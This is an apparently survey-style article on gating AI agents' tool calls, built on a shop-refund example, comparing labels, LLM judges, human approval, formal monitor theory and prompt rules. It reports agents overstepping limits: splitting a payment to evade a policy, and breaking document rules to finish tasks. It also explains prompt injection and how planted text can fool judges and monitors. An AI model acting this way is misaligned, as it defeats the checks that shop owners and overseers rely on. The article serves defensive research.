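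The attacker's account number might still reach the refund tool if the planning model has the separate model extract "the account for the refund" from the message, then passes the answer on without reading it. The account number keeps its untrusted label from the message through the extracted answer to the refund's account field. The gate requires a trusted value in that field, so it blocks the call. Costa and colleagues give the similar example of a messaging tool, where the recipient must be trusted but the message may include untrusted text. The shop could likewise require a trusted account and amount, but let a note to the customer use text from the ticket.

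The check works only if the labels are correct. If the shop mistakenly marks ticket text as trusted, the 900-dollar refund passes. If the agent takes the order number from the customer's message instead of the login, the legitimate refund fails. A tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so the order record, including the card number in it, becomes untrusted.

Another kind of label in FIDES lists who may read a piece of data. When the agent combines data from two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, Ana and the shop's staff may read Ana's order, while Ben and the staff may read Ben's. Only staff may read a message that combines both orders, so the gate blocks the agent from emailing it to Ana. This rule also stops planted text from getting an agent to email 20 customers' addresses to a stranger. The labels track only direct movements of data, so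 someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still learn a little from its choices.

CaMeL, a related design, represents the agent's plan as a program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program is written in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL labels inputs by origin and checks them at each tool call. A plan for the shop might look up the order, ask a separate model whether the parcel is missing and, if so, refund the order's price to its original card. The ticket can affect that model's answer, but it can't add a step to the plan. *Sapien* objects that a fixed plan suits only tasks whose steps the planner can lay out beforehand. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that even restricted Python has features that make a program's data flows hard to analyse, and proposes a purpose-built language instead.

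*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that these systems treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted. A gate that checks only labels therefore misses the planning model's mistakes. If the model has read only trusted data but misreads a price of 90.00 dollars as 900, the labels pass the check and the refund goes through. *Sapien* makes this objection to information-flow systems in general. The shop should keep its 100-dollar rule even if it adopts labels.

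### A second model as judge

Some bad actions break no rule because nobody thought to write one. A gate can try to catch these by using another language model to check whether the action makes sense. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source security toolkit, which includes an experimental component of this kind called AlignmentCheck. Much of the toolkit filters text, but AlignmentCheck compares an agent's latest action with what the user asked for.

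The judge receives the user's goal, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the action the agent has selected. It writes down what it observes, reasons about whether the action pursues an unintended goal, and returns true or false. In one test case, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent visited one of the sites and then tried to open a third, unrelated site. The judge flagged the attempt. A rule gate that let the agent read any web page would have allowed it.

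The 900-dollar refund is a harder case for the judge because the goal is to deal with a support ticket, and refunds are a normal way to do that. Under AlignmentCheck's prompt, the judge should pass actions that are related to the goal even if they don't directly serve it. The prompt also includes the line "When in doubt, assume the action is not misaligned". This reduces false blocks but could let the refund through. The judge has a better chance of catching it if the agent writes in its reasoning that it is sending the money because of an instruction in the ticket. Chennabasappa and colleagues say agents often do this. The shop could also put its refund limits in the goal, though a line of code would check the amount more reliably.

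The judge is a language model, so planted text might fool it too. To reduce this risk, AlignmentCheck doesn't show the judge the results of tool calls. The ticket can then reach the judge only through what the agent writes. But the order record is also the result of a tool call, so the judge can't look up the original card to check what the agent wrote, even though the attacker may already control the agent.

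Judging well also takes a large model. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that small models raised too many false alarms. Two checks in a printed example took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, while the rules in *Before the Tool Call* took a median of 53 milliseconds. The delay is acceptable for an occasional refund, but it would add up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

*Sapien* uses a judge in a more limited way, which seems safer. A rule can send a model a yes-or-no question about specific text, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model's answer can block a call that the other rules allow, but it can't permit one that they block. The shop could ask whether a reply to a customer promises money. An attacker who fooled the judge could get a false promise into the reply, but still couldn't change the recipient or issue a refund.

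### A person's approval

The shop's gate sends the 900-dollar refund to an employee, who can use information that the other designs lack. The employee might know that the customer phoned yesterday to complain, or might call the customer to ask whether the new account is real. To decide well, the employee has to see exactly what will happen. Aravind gives the example of a coding agent that is supposed to clear out old build files but proposes a command that would delete more than necessary. A user who sees the exact command can reject it, but a summary such as "clean up build files" would hide the problem.

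For the refund, the screen should show the amount and account from the call, and it should use the shop's records to show the card that paid for the order and any earlier refunds. The employee may want to read the ticket too, but the screen should mark it as the customer's words. If the employee sees only the ticket and the agent's explanation, both may reflect the attacker's version of events.

Approval has to cover the same values that the refund tool receives, and those values can change without an elaborate attack. If the software has the model generate the call again after approval, the new call may be different. A call may also contain a reference, such as "the customer's default account", that points to a different account by the time the payment goes out. FIDES's variables could cause the same problem if the approval screen showed a variable's name instead of the account number inside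 it.

To prevent a call from running if it has changed since approval, the gate can first replace every reference with its actual value, then save the complete call when the employee approves it. Just before execution, the gate compares the call with the saved copy and refuses to run it if anything has changed. The single-use grants that Wu and colleagues proposed serve the same purpose.

Later additions to the software can break the link between an approval and the action it covers. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that lets users install scripts to run before a tool call. These scripts can block the call, change its arguments or override an approval decision. They are useful for enforcing a company's own rules. But if a script changed the arguments after a person had approved them, the agent would take an action that the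 person had not approved. The gate should run any such script before it asks for approval, or ask again afterwards.

People can also approve changes to the rules, as in Progent. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval in one set of benchmark tests, so this takes less of people's time than reviewing every action. But each decision matters more, because an employee who approves a rule allowing refunds to any account risks every later refund under it, rather than the sum of a single refund to a new account. The approval screen should therefore show which new calls the change would permit.

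### Who writes the rules

In most of these designs, somebody has to turn what the shop wants into conditions that a program can check. The shop's developers know the tools, its managers know the refund policy, and the user knows the task. Progent lets each of them contribute a policy, in order of priority. If the shop's policy forbids a call, a policy written for one task can't permit it. In the published procedure, an explicit "allow" from the higher policy is also final, so if the shop's policy allowed all refunds under 100 dollars, a stricter rule for one ticket would have no effect. The shop should therefore use its own policy mainly for bans and leave most permissions to the policy for each task.

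A model can also write rules from plain English, as in Progent and *Sapien*. In *Sapien*, the model drafts a policy with an explanation, then checks the draft against a checklist and corrects it in a further call. This took 43 to 100 seconds on average for short benchmark tasks, depending on the model. A shop with hundreds of similar tickets would do better to generate one template, have a person check it, and fill in the order and card number for each ticket.

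*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns the rules from an agent's past behaviour, because people can't list every acceptable input by hand. An agent that books travel, for example, would need a list of every possible destination. The system records the agent during a trial period in which users give it only legitimate tasks. It groups similar inputs into general patterns, such as any email address at the company's domain, and builds a map of which tools have followed which. After the trial, the gate checks each tool call against the patterns and the map.

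If the shop's trial included only refunds under 100 dollars to original cards, the system could learn to reject the 900-dollar refund without anyone writing a limit. But it could reject an honest customer whose old card had expired, if no such case came up in the trial. Approving a fraudulent refund is a more dangerous mistake. If the trial included a successful fraud, the system could learn that refunds to new accounts are normal. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during the trial, and suggest excluding rare inputs or having staff review them. Excluding rare inputs would probably remove the fraud, along with any refund for an expired card.

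The map of tool calls records which tool directly followed which, so as defined it could also permit a sequence that joins parts of two trial runs, even if no run contained the whole sequence. Suppose the agent read customer records and then wrote a file in one run, and in another it wrote a file at the same stage and then emailed it. The map would allow the agent to read the records, write them to a file and email the file. The patterns for the email's recipient might still block the email.

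The gate enforces a rule exactly, mistakes included, wherever the rule comes from. If a developer sets the refund limit at 10,000 because he thinks the tool counts in cents, but it counts in dollars, the gate will allow the 900-dollar refund every time. *Sapien*'s tests found real mistakes of this kind. One generated policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled a parameter's name, so the rule didn't apply to the real parameter. Mistakes also blocked legitimate work, as when a policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

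Software can find some of these errors. Comparing each rule with the tool's list of parameters would catch the misspelled name, as *Sapien* notes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* covers tools in Progent that check a policy's types and look for overlapping conditions, but still describes writing policies by hand as error-prone. These checks can't detect the confusion between cents and dollars, because 10,000 is a valid number. The shop could find that mistake by testing the policy on last month's refunds and a few others that the gate should stop.

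### Removing the tool instead

If good rules are so hard to write, it may be better not to give the agent dangerous tools at all. Bui makes a version of this argument from experience with OpenDev. To plan a change to a program, OpenDev starts a separate planning agent that has tools for reading files but none for writing them. The planning agent never sees a description of the writing tools, so it cannot request them. This was simpler and more reliable than an earlier version, which switched the main agent into a restricted planning mode where it sometimes got stuck.

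Least privilege is an old security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. It applies to an agent's tools and to credentials such as the payment key. If the job doesn't require an action, removing the tool for it is clearly better than adding a gate, because there is no rule to get wrong and nobody has to review requests. The shop's agent has no reason to delete logs or change its own permissions, so it shouldn't have tools for either.

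However, removing a tool doesn't help when the agent needs it for its job. The shop wants its agent to issue 80-dollar refunds. Without the refund tool, the agent can only prepare the paperwork, and staff must issue every refund. That may be the right choice for a small shop with few refunds, but it gives up most of the benefit of having the agent. A coding agent likewise can't do its job without changing files. Once a user has approved a plan, OpenDev's main agent carries it out with full access to the writing tools, and Bui keeps runtime approvals and other checks for that stage.

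In *Sapien*'s tests on long tasks, the attacks misused tools that the task needed, and the paper's rules ruled out about twice as many of them as a list of permitted tools did. A list can keep a refund tool away from an agent that only summarises email, but once an agent needs the tool, the list doesn't limit the amount or the account.

The shop can also replace a dangerous tool with a narrower one. It could swap a tool that pays any amount to any account for one that takes only an order number and an amount, and always pays the original card. The call then has no field for the attacker's account. *Sapien* makes the related point that rules work best on narrow tools, because a payment tool's effects are clear from its arguments, while those of a tool that runs any Python program are not. The shop still needs a gate to limit the amount of each refund and the total, but the gate can be wrong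 in fewer ways.

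## What can be proved about a gate

A proof about a gate can cover every sequence of actions an agent might request, including those an attacker designs, rather than just the attacks somebody thought to test. It holds only under stated assumptions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) offers a theory of this kind for agents that use tools. Ray acknowledges that much of it adapts older results about programs that monitor other programs.

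### The gate as a function

Ray defines a gate as a function of three inputs:

$$g(h, a, s) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{block},\ \text{sub}(a')\}$$

The history *h* is the sequence of actions that have taken effect, and *a* is the action the agent proposes. The scores *s* come from judges, which rate from 0 to 1 how likely the action is to break some condition. A gate that uses only rules receives exact yes-or-no facts, such as whether the account matches the order. The verdict sub(*a′*) replaces the proposed action with another, *a′*. There is no separate verdict for holding an action until a person decides. Ray's results cover a human reviewer only if that person always returns a safe action.

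A policy *P* is the set of runs that the shop accepts. A bad prefix is a beginning that puts a run outside *P* no matter what actions follow. If the shop caps refunds at 100 dollars per order, a refund of 80 dollars followed by one of 30 dollars on the same order is a bad prefix, because no later action can bring the total back within the cap.

Let *p* be the run that the agent proposes and *c* the committed run, which contains only the actions that take effect. The first *n* actions of each are *p*<sub>≤n</sub> and *c*<sub>≤n</sub>. A gate is sound if it never commits a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes:

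$$\text{for every } p \text{ and } n:\quad c_{\le n} \text{ is not a bad prefix of } P$$

A gate is transparent if it leaves acceptable runs alone:

$$\text{if } p \in P, \text{ then for every } n:\quad c_{\le n} = p_{\le n}$$

When the agent proposes refunds of 80 and 30 dollars, a sound gate can allow the first but must block the second. When it proposes 60 and 40, a transparent gate must allow both. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out the same two principles for program monitors and points out that a monitor can be sound just by blocking every action. A gate that allows every action is transparent, so either property is of little use without the other.

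### A policy as a small automaton

Suppose the shop adopts the policy "no outside email after reading a confidential file". Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used almost the same example in 2000, with a rule against sending any message after reading a file. He wrote such policies as automata, which are machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. The shop's policy needs two states:

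```
clear:     read a confidential file  -> allow, go to "exposed"
           anything else             -> allow, stay in "clear"
exposed:   outside email             -> block, stay in "exposed"
           anything else             -> allow, stay in "exposed"
```

The agent starts in "clear" and proposes four actions:

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
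| 1 | Email a customer | clear | allow | clear |
| 2 | Read the confidential supplier contract | clear | allow | exposed |
| 3 | Email a colleague at the shop | exposed | allow | exposed |
| 4 | Email the customer again | exposed | block | exposed |

The emails in steps 1 and 4 could be identical, so a gate that checked each call separately couldn't enforce this policy. The automaton needs to record only whether the agent has read a confidential file.

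The gate is sound because the state is "exposed" exactly when the committed run contains a confidential read, and the gate allows outside email only in "clear". Therefore no outside email can follow a confidential read in a committed run of any length. The gate is also transparent, because it blocks only actions that would break the policy.

Schneider's monitor would have terminated the agent at step 4. He also considered monitors that notify the program of a violation so that it can try something else. Adding this option to termination doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce, but it is more convenient for the shop.

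### Which policies a gate can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can intervene only by halting the run. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, meaning policies where every violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired later. The proof uses three constraints. The monitor observes one run at a time and has no information about what the program will do next. It has to stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step might have fixed the problem, because the program might end before that step. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

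The refund cap and the email rule are safety properties. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" is not, because the email might still come however long the customer has waited. Ray uses a similar example to show the problem this creates for a gate. A gate that allows the refund isn't sound, because the agent may never send the email. A gate that blocks the refund isn't transparent, because it may interfere with a run in which the agent would have sent the email.

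A monitor can't enforce every policy that is a safety property. For example, "No customer waits more than ten minutes for a reply" is violated at a definite moment, but a gate can't prevent the violation by blocking actions, because time passes anyway.

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton, which can do both, could hold back the refund until the agent proposes the confirmation email, then release the two together. This extra power depends on delaying actions. If the monitor must release each acceptable action before considering the next, and the program can attempt actions in any order, the monitor can still enforce only safety properties. Once it has changed the start of a run, it can't undo the change if later actions would have made the original run acceptable.

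Ligatti and colleagues consider this stricter standard right when a program needs the result of one action before it continues. Agents often need such results, but designs such as *Kairos* let the agent continue against a provisional state, which restores some of the gate's power to delay actions.

Ray's first theorem applies these ideas to gates. Assume that every fact the gate checks is correct and that a block has no outside effect of its own. Then a deterministic gate can enforce a policy both soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish good histories from bad ones. (The policy must also accept at least one run.)

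One direction of the proof generalises the email example, in which the gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would make the history bad. For the other direction, suppose a policy forbids some endless run, but every finite beginning of that run could still continue in a way that complies. A transparent gate has to allow each next action because the run might still comply, so it allows the whole forbidden run and isn't sound. The argument still holds if the gate chooses verdicts at random or substitutes actions, though a good substitute may inconvenience the user less than a block.

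The shop can often replace an unenforceable policy with an enforceable one. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, propose that the software around an agent should accept a task as complete only when the log contains evidence that other software can check. The shop could apply this with the rule "never close a ticket that has a refund but no confirmation email", which is a safety property. The rule doesn't guarantee that the email is sent, because the agent could stop work and leave the ticket open, but staff would at least see the open ticket.

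Schneider also showed that several monitors running in tandem enforce all of their policies, so the shop can write its refund cap and email rule separately. Ng and colleagues restate this for agents, relying on standard results for the proof. Verification is simplest when each monitor watches different events, as the monitors for the refund cap and email rule would. When monitors share events, the verification work can grow exponentially.

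### Checking whether a policy can ever block anything

A gate can enforce a policy perfectly even if the policy is useless. For example, a developer might write a rule whose conditions can never all be true, so it never blocks a call. Ideally, software would detect this before the shop relied on the rule.

Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if the policy language includes two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so someone could write a policy that blocks an action only if a given program eventually halts. It has been known since the 1930s that no general method can decide whether programs halt.

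The check becomes possible if counters can only rise and the policy compares each one with a fixed number. With a cap of 100 dollars and refunds in whole dollars, the checking program needs to distinguish only 102 values for a total (0 to 100, and "over 100"). It doesn't matter how far over the total is, since it can never come back down. If every customer has a separate total under the same rule, checking one customer is enough. The check may still take a long time for a complicated policy, but it will finish.

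These restrictions still allow most of the rules the shop needs, including spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending after a user withdraws permission. To enforce a daily limit, the shop can start a new counter each day rather than resetting the old one, though it then depends on a trusted clock. The check has a narrow purpose, however, and would pass the rule with the mistaken limit of 10,000 dollars, because an agent could in principle ask for more.

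### Why a judge gives a weaker promise

The first theorem assumes the facts are correct. A program can compare two account numbers exactly, but deciding whether an email contains a customer's private information requires interpretation, and a judge will sometimes get it wrong. A judge's miss rate β is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it stops.

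The gate can usually reduce misses by blocking at a lower score, but this increases false blocks. For a single decision with fixed information, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to identify the best possible trade-off. The best rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the action were a violation with how likely it would be if the action were legitimate, and blocks the actions with the highest ratio. No combination of judges using the same information can do better than this rule, so improving on it requires more information.

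Ray uses 123 pairs of identical tool calls to show how much a judge's information can matter. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than guess. A 7-billion-parameter model that saw the source of the instruction gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. AlignmentCheck loses some information of this kind by hiding tool results from its judge.

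Even a small miss rate becomes serious when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a judge misses 2% of fraudulent requests and an attacker makes 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't change the chance of a miss on another, the judge catches all of them with probability 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. The chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

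or about 64%. In an ordinary run most actions are legitimate. If only one action in ten is a violation, and violations also occur independently, the chance of at least one miss over 50 actions is 1 − 0.998<sup>50</sup>, or about 10%.

Real attempts may not be independent. If the attacker sends the same ticket 50 times and the judge always gives it the same score, the total chance stays at 2%. If the attacker varies the wording so that each attempt probes a different weakness, the chance could exceed 64% and, in the extreme case, reach 100% (50 × 2%). In contrast, a correct rule against refunds over 100 dollars will refuse a 900-dollar request on all 50 attempts.

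Ray also shows how to limit the total risk without assuming independence. To keep the chance of any miss in *H* actions below δ, the shop sets the judge's threshold so that the expected miss rate per action is at most δ/*H*. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The shop chooses the threshold using a collection of known violations. The guarantee averages over the collections the shop might have drawn and requires future violations to be statistically like the collected ones.

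For a total risk of 5% over 50 actions, the target is 0.1% per action. Under Ray's procedure, the shop would need at least 999 examples of violations, and with fewer it blocks everything. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the risk by 50, so as few as 19 runs could be enough, but future runs as a whole have to resemble the collected ones.

Ray tried the procedure on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face planted instructions. The target applied to each decision separately. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything, because half of the 35 attacks were too few to set a threshold. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge had a false-block rate of only 3% with the same 10% target.

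An attacker can also undermine the calibration itself by planting text that makes violations look safer to the judge. If this raises the miss rate by at most η per action, Ray's bound on the total risk becomes

$$\delta + H\eta$$

With δ at 5% and 50 actions, an increase of one percentage point raises the bound to 55%. An increase of two points raises it above 100%, which makes it meaningless. The shop could compensate with a stricter threshold, but only if it had verified that η was below 0.1 percentage points. Trying out attacks can't verify this, because there may be worse attacks that haven't been found.

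Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically until a gate blocks them, after which one makes a legitimate request and the other may make a new bad one. If the judge can't tell good requests from bad, avoiding all risk with the second agent requires blocking more legitimate requests. Ray proves that no analysis of ungated runs and judge scores can distinguish the two cases, so developers have to run the agent with the gate in place. When Ray reran 389 attacked tasks with and without a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it.

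### What the proofs leave out

A proof of soundness covers only the policy as written. Schneider warns that "send" in the email rule has to include every way of sending a message, some of which may be buried deep in the system. If the agent can also put a file in a shared folder that outsiders can open, the automaton treats this as "anything else" and allows it even in the "exposed" state. The agent could then share the contract with outsiders, and the gate would still be sound for the written policy.

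The attacker may also supply the arguments. In step 1 of the example, the gate allows an outside email without checking who chose the recipient or the text. Planted instructions could make the agent email customers a link to a fake payment page before it reads any confidential file, and the run would still obey the policy. The automaton also stays in "clear" if the agent reads a supplier contract that nobody marked as confidential.

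Finally, the proofs assume complete mediation, which Schneider leaves to the system's builders, so they don't cover an action that bypasses the gate.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, explains how this assumption can fail. Publishing a file may appear as a shell command in one system, a tool call in another and a change in a hosted session in a third. Some integrations can stop the action beforehand, while others only receive a record of it afterwards. Wang therefore proposes that each approval record state whether the approval could have paused the action. Otherwise, an auditor might mistake a record of an action for evidence that a gate had controlled it.

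### Labels and what the user meant

Information-flow labels, such as those in FIDES, provide a separate guarantee that covers only where data came from and who may see it.

Suppose a manager tells the agent to "send Ben the sales figures", and the agent picks the wrong one of two Bens in the staff directory. The request came from the manager, the address from the directory and the figures from the shop's database, so every label is trusted. If both Bens are allowed to see the figures, the email also satisfies the rule about readers, so the gate applies its rules correctly and still allows the email to the wrong Ben.

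Labels can also block actions the user intended. If the manager asks the agent to pay whatever amount is on a supplier's invoice, the amount comes from an outside document. A gate that requires a trusted amount will block the payment, even though the manager chose to rely on the invoice.

Some of this overblocking happens because a monitor sees only one run. Whether a confidential file influenced an email depends on what the email would have said if the file had been different, so finding out requires comparing two possible runs. Schneider concludes that monitors can't enforce a ban on information flow exactly and have to enforce something stricter. Labels do this by treating everything that might have been influenced as if it had been. The email automaton is stricter still, since after one confidential read it blocks even a note about opening hours.

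A gate could compare the final action with a structured record of the user's intent, as Wu and colleagues propose. They state that passing this check shows only that the action matches the record, which may not capture what the person wanted. If a model fills in the record and chooses the wrong Ben, an email to that Ben will pass. Showing the manager Ben's surname and department before sending would give her a chance to notice the mistake.

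## Gates compared with instructions in the prompt

The shop could skip the gate and write its refund rule into the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. "Never refund more than 100 dollars, and only to the original card" takes a minute to write and needs no new software. Agents often obey such rules, but whether the shop also needs a gate depends on how often they break them.

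### How a rule in the prompt works

When the refund rule is in the system prompt, the model reads it as part of the same text as the customer's ticket, including anything an attacker typed there. If someone writes in the ticket that a manager has waived the usual limit, the model has to act on one of two conflicting statements. Good training makes the model likely to follow the shop's rule, but if it breaks the rule, the refund tool still runs the call.

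A gate compares the amount in the call with 100, whatever the ticket contains. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle to rules that depend on approval. Its gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, not from the agent's claims. If planted text convinces the agent that the manager has approved a refund, the gate still has no record of an approval and blocks the call.

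This advantage depends on complete mediation. If the agent can get round the gate, the rule in the prompt is the only one left.

Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, says that a system prompt can describe a boundary but "cannot enforce one". He was speaking in a Help Net Security interview, *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He is right about the mechanism, but his statement doesn't show how often an agent will cross the boundary.

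A model's decision under a prompt instruction can change during a conversation, even without an attack. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a user's own device. The model was allowed to send some email addresses to a cloud service but had to withhold a restricted one. After correctly sending two permitted addresses, it sent the restricted one. When the earlier questions were about room numbers instead, it refused the same request. A rule gate that checks each address against a list would return the same result both times.

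A model may also obey a rule in conversation and break it once it has tools. In an example from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model without tools refused a payment request that would break its policy. Given the same prompt and a transfer tool, it split the payment into two transfers of 1,000 dollars each. In one category of 100 tests, Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited calls 82% of the time, though the test environment blocked them. Testing a prompt rule in a chat window is therefore a poor way to predict what an agent will do with the refund tool.

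### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others, and Yu and colleagues summarise several methods. The "instruction hierarchy" trains models to rank system instructions above text from third parties. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions. Attacks on Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model succeeded only 1.9% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark.

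For comparison, in Yu and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests, attacks on a model without this training succeeded between 7% and 70% of the time, depending on the type of task. The models differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training alone, but it suggests that ranking instructions helps a great deal. Some attacks still succeed because the model has to learn the ranking and can misapply it. The model must still recognise which words are an instruction and where they came from, and the tool still runs whatever call the model writes.

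Ranking instructions by source could also lead a model to discount the shop's own rules. Suppose the shop keeps its refund limits in a staff manual and the agent looks them up there. The manual then arrives as a tool result, just as an attacker's text does, and a model that has learned to discount instructions in tool results may discount the manual too.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern consistent with this, although they didn't test whether training caused it. They gave 12 open models office tasks that the models could finish only by breaking a rule. On average, the models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document. All 12 models broke the document rules more often.

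### Tests that compare prompts with gates

*Before the Tool Call* describes a contest in which members of the public tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the gate had high limits and allowed any merchant, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a 5,000-dollar prize went unclaimed.

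*Before the Tool Call* says that the contest's hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so the gate would have refused an honest customer's transfer too. The result shows that persuading the model didn't get a call past the gate, but not that the gate could tell good transfers from bad ones. The contest also didn't test the same rule in both the prompt and the gate, because the easy level's gate allowed 581 of the 586 calls it received. About a quarter of the attempts (202 of 788) never produced a transfer call, which is the most informative result about the model itself. Participants chose their own levels, and the author's company ran the contest.

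Besides intercepting tool calls, *ElephantBroker* inserts the relevant rules into the prompt, which it calls advisory enforcement. It says this is effective in "approximately 95% of cases", but doesn't define a case or report an experiment behind the figure. Its evaluation consists of software tests that check whether the components work as designed, so the 95% is an assumption. The paper considers even a gap of about 5% unacceptable for payments, deletions and production deployments.

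*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) measures the effect of a prompt. Without a policy in the prompt, agents broke the organisation's rules in 286 of 300 risky cases. Adding the general rules to the system prompt reduced this to 122, according to people who reviewed every record. The prompt left out facts about particular people and files that the agents needed to apply the rules. A gate connected to the organisation's records could look up such facts for each call, as the shop's gate looks up the original card.

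Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or a retailer under a written policy. The agent, a small open model called gemma-4-26B, had the policy in its prompt in every run. In half the runs, a gate also enforced rules that software had extracted from the policy. Each condition had 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs. Yu and colleagues then used a separate, hand-written set of rules to count how many of the calls that changed a booking or an order had broken the policy.

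| Domain | Condition | Calls that changed something | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Policy in prompt | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline | Policy in prompt and gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | Policy in prompt | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | Policy in prompt and gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The agent's most common violation was making a change without first getting the customer's confirmation. Part of the gap depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. If a single "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer, still well above the 2.6% and 5.3% with the gate. When a second model rechecked a sample of 160 calls, its verdicts matched those of the hand-written rules only about half the time. Yu and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to the wording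 of the confirmation rule or to the second model's errors.

A gate could also reduce violations by stopping the agent from doing its job. On the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it. But the share of runs in which it completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, because a wrongly changed booking usually makes the task fail anyway and a blocked agent can try something else. On the retail tasks, the number of changes hardly fell. The share of runs completed without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% under the strict reading of confirmation and barely changed under the looser one.

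Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two parts of the policy for which the gate had no rule, including the part that governs where a refund may go. The prompt was the only protection against those 21 calls, and it did not prevent them.

Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners, and tested their own gate. With Llama-3.3-70B, an older but larger model, the violation rate on the airline tasks was even higher without the gate, at 86.9%, and fell to 7.1% with it. Neither model is among the best current systems, which might follow the prompt better, so the safest conclusion is that a gate can correct a model that follows its prompt badly.

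The researchers also compared defences against planted instructions on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with gemma-4-26B as the agent. Two of the defences change only the prompt. One, called spotlighting, marks outside text with delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking outside text | 36.5% | 77.1% |
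| Repeating the request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools for each task | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Gate | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Repeating the request didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, but about a third of attacks still succeeded. The gate stopped every transfer to the attacker's account, though in 8 of 288 attacked runs the planted text still led the agent to pay somebody the user had paid before. The gate also blocked some legitimate payments. On a separate set of Slack tasks, the same kind of gate cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. A company with a gate that strict would probably switch it off and go back to relying on instructions in the prompt.

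### Broken rules with no attacker

Besides planted text, pressure to finish a task can make agents break rules more often. In a second round of tests, Lee and colleagues told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and had software send it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Violations rose from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules stated by the user, and from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents. Many developers include similar instructions so agents finish long jobs unattended.

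The agents had usually read the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document violations in this round, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of its work tools. A second model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. The agents most often cited the user's goal as justification. Often the agent found the normal route blocked and took an emergency route that the document reserved for other situations.

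For example, a finance procedure might require two signatures before a payment, while the payment tool shows only one. A gate rule that refuses any payment with a missing signature would be easy to write, because the payment record contains all the information required. The rule would also have to cover the emergency route.

Lee and colleagues designed every task so that the agent had to choose between the goal and the rule, and nobody was available to grant an exception. Such conflicts are less common in ordinary work, so these rates overstate how often an agent would break a rule there. The rates are also averages, and individual models differed widely. With the instruction to persist, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. A shop that relies on the prompt therefore has to retest its rule whenever it changes models.

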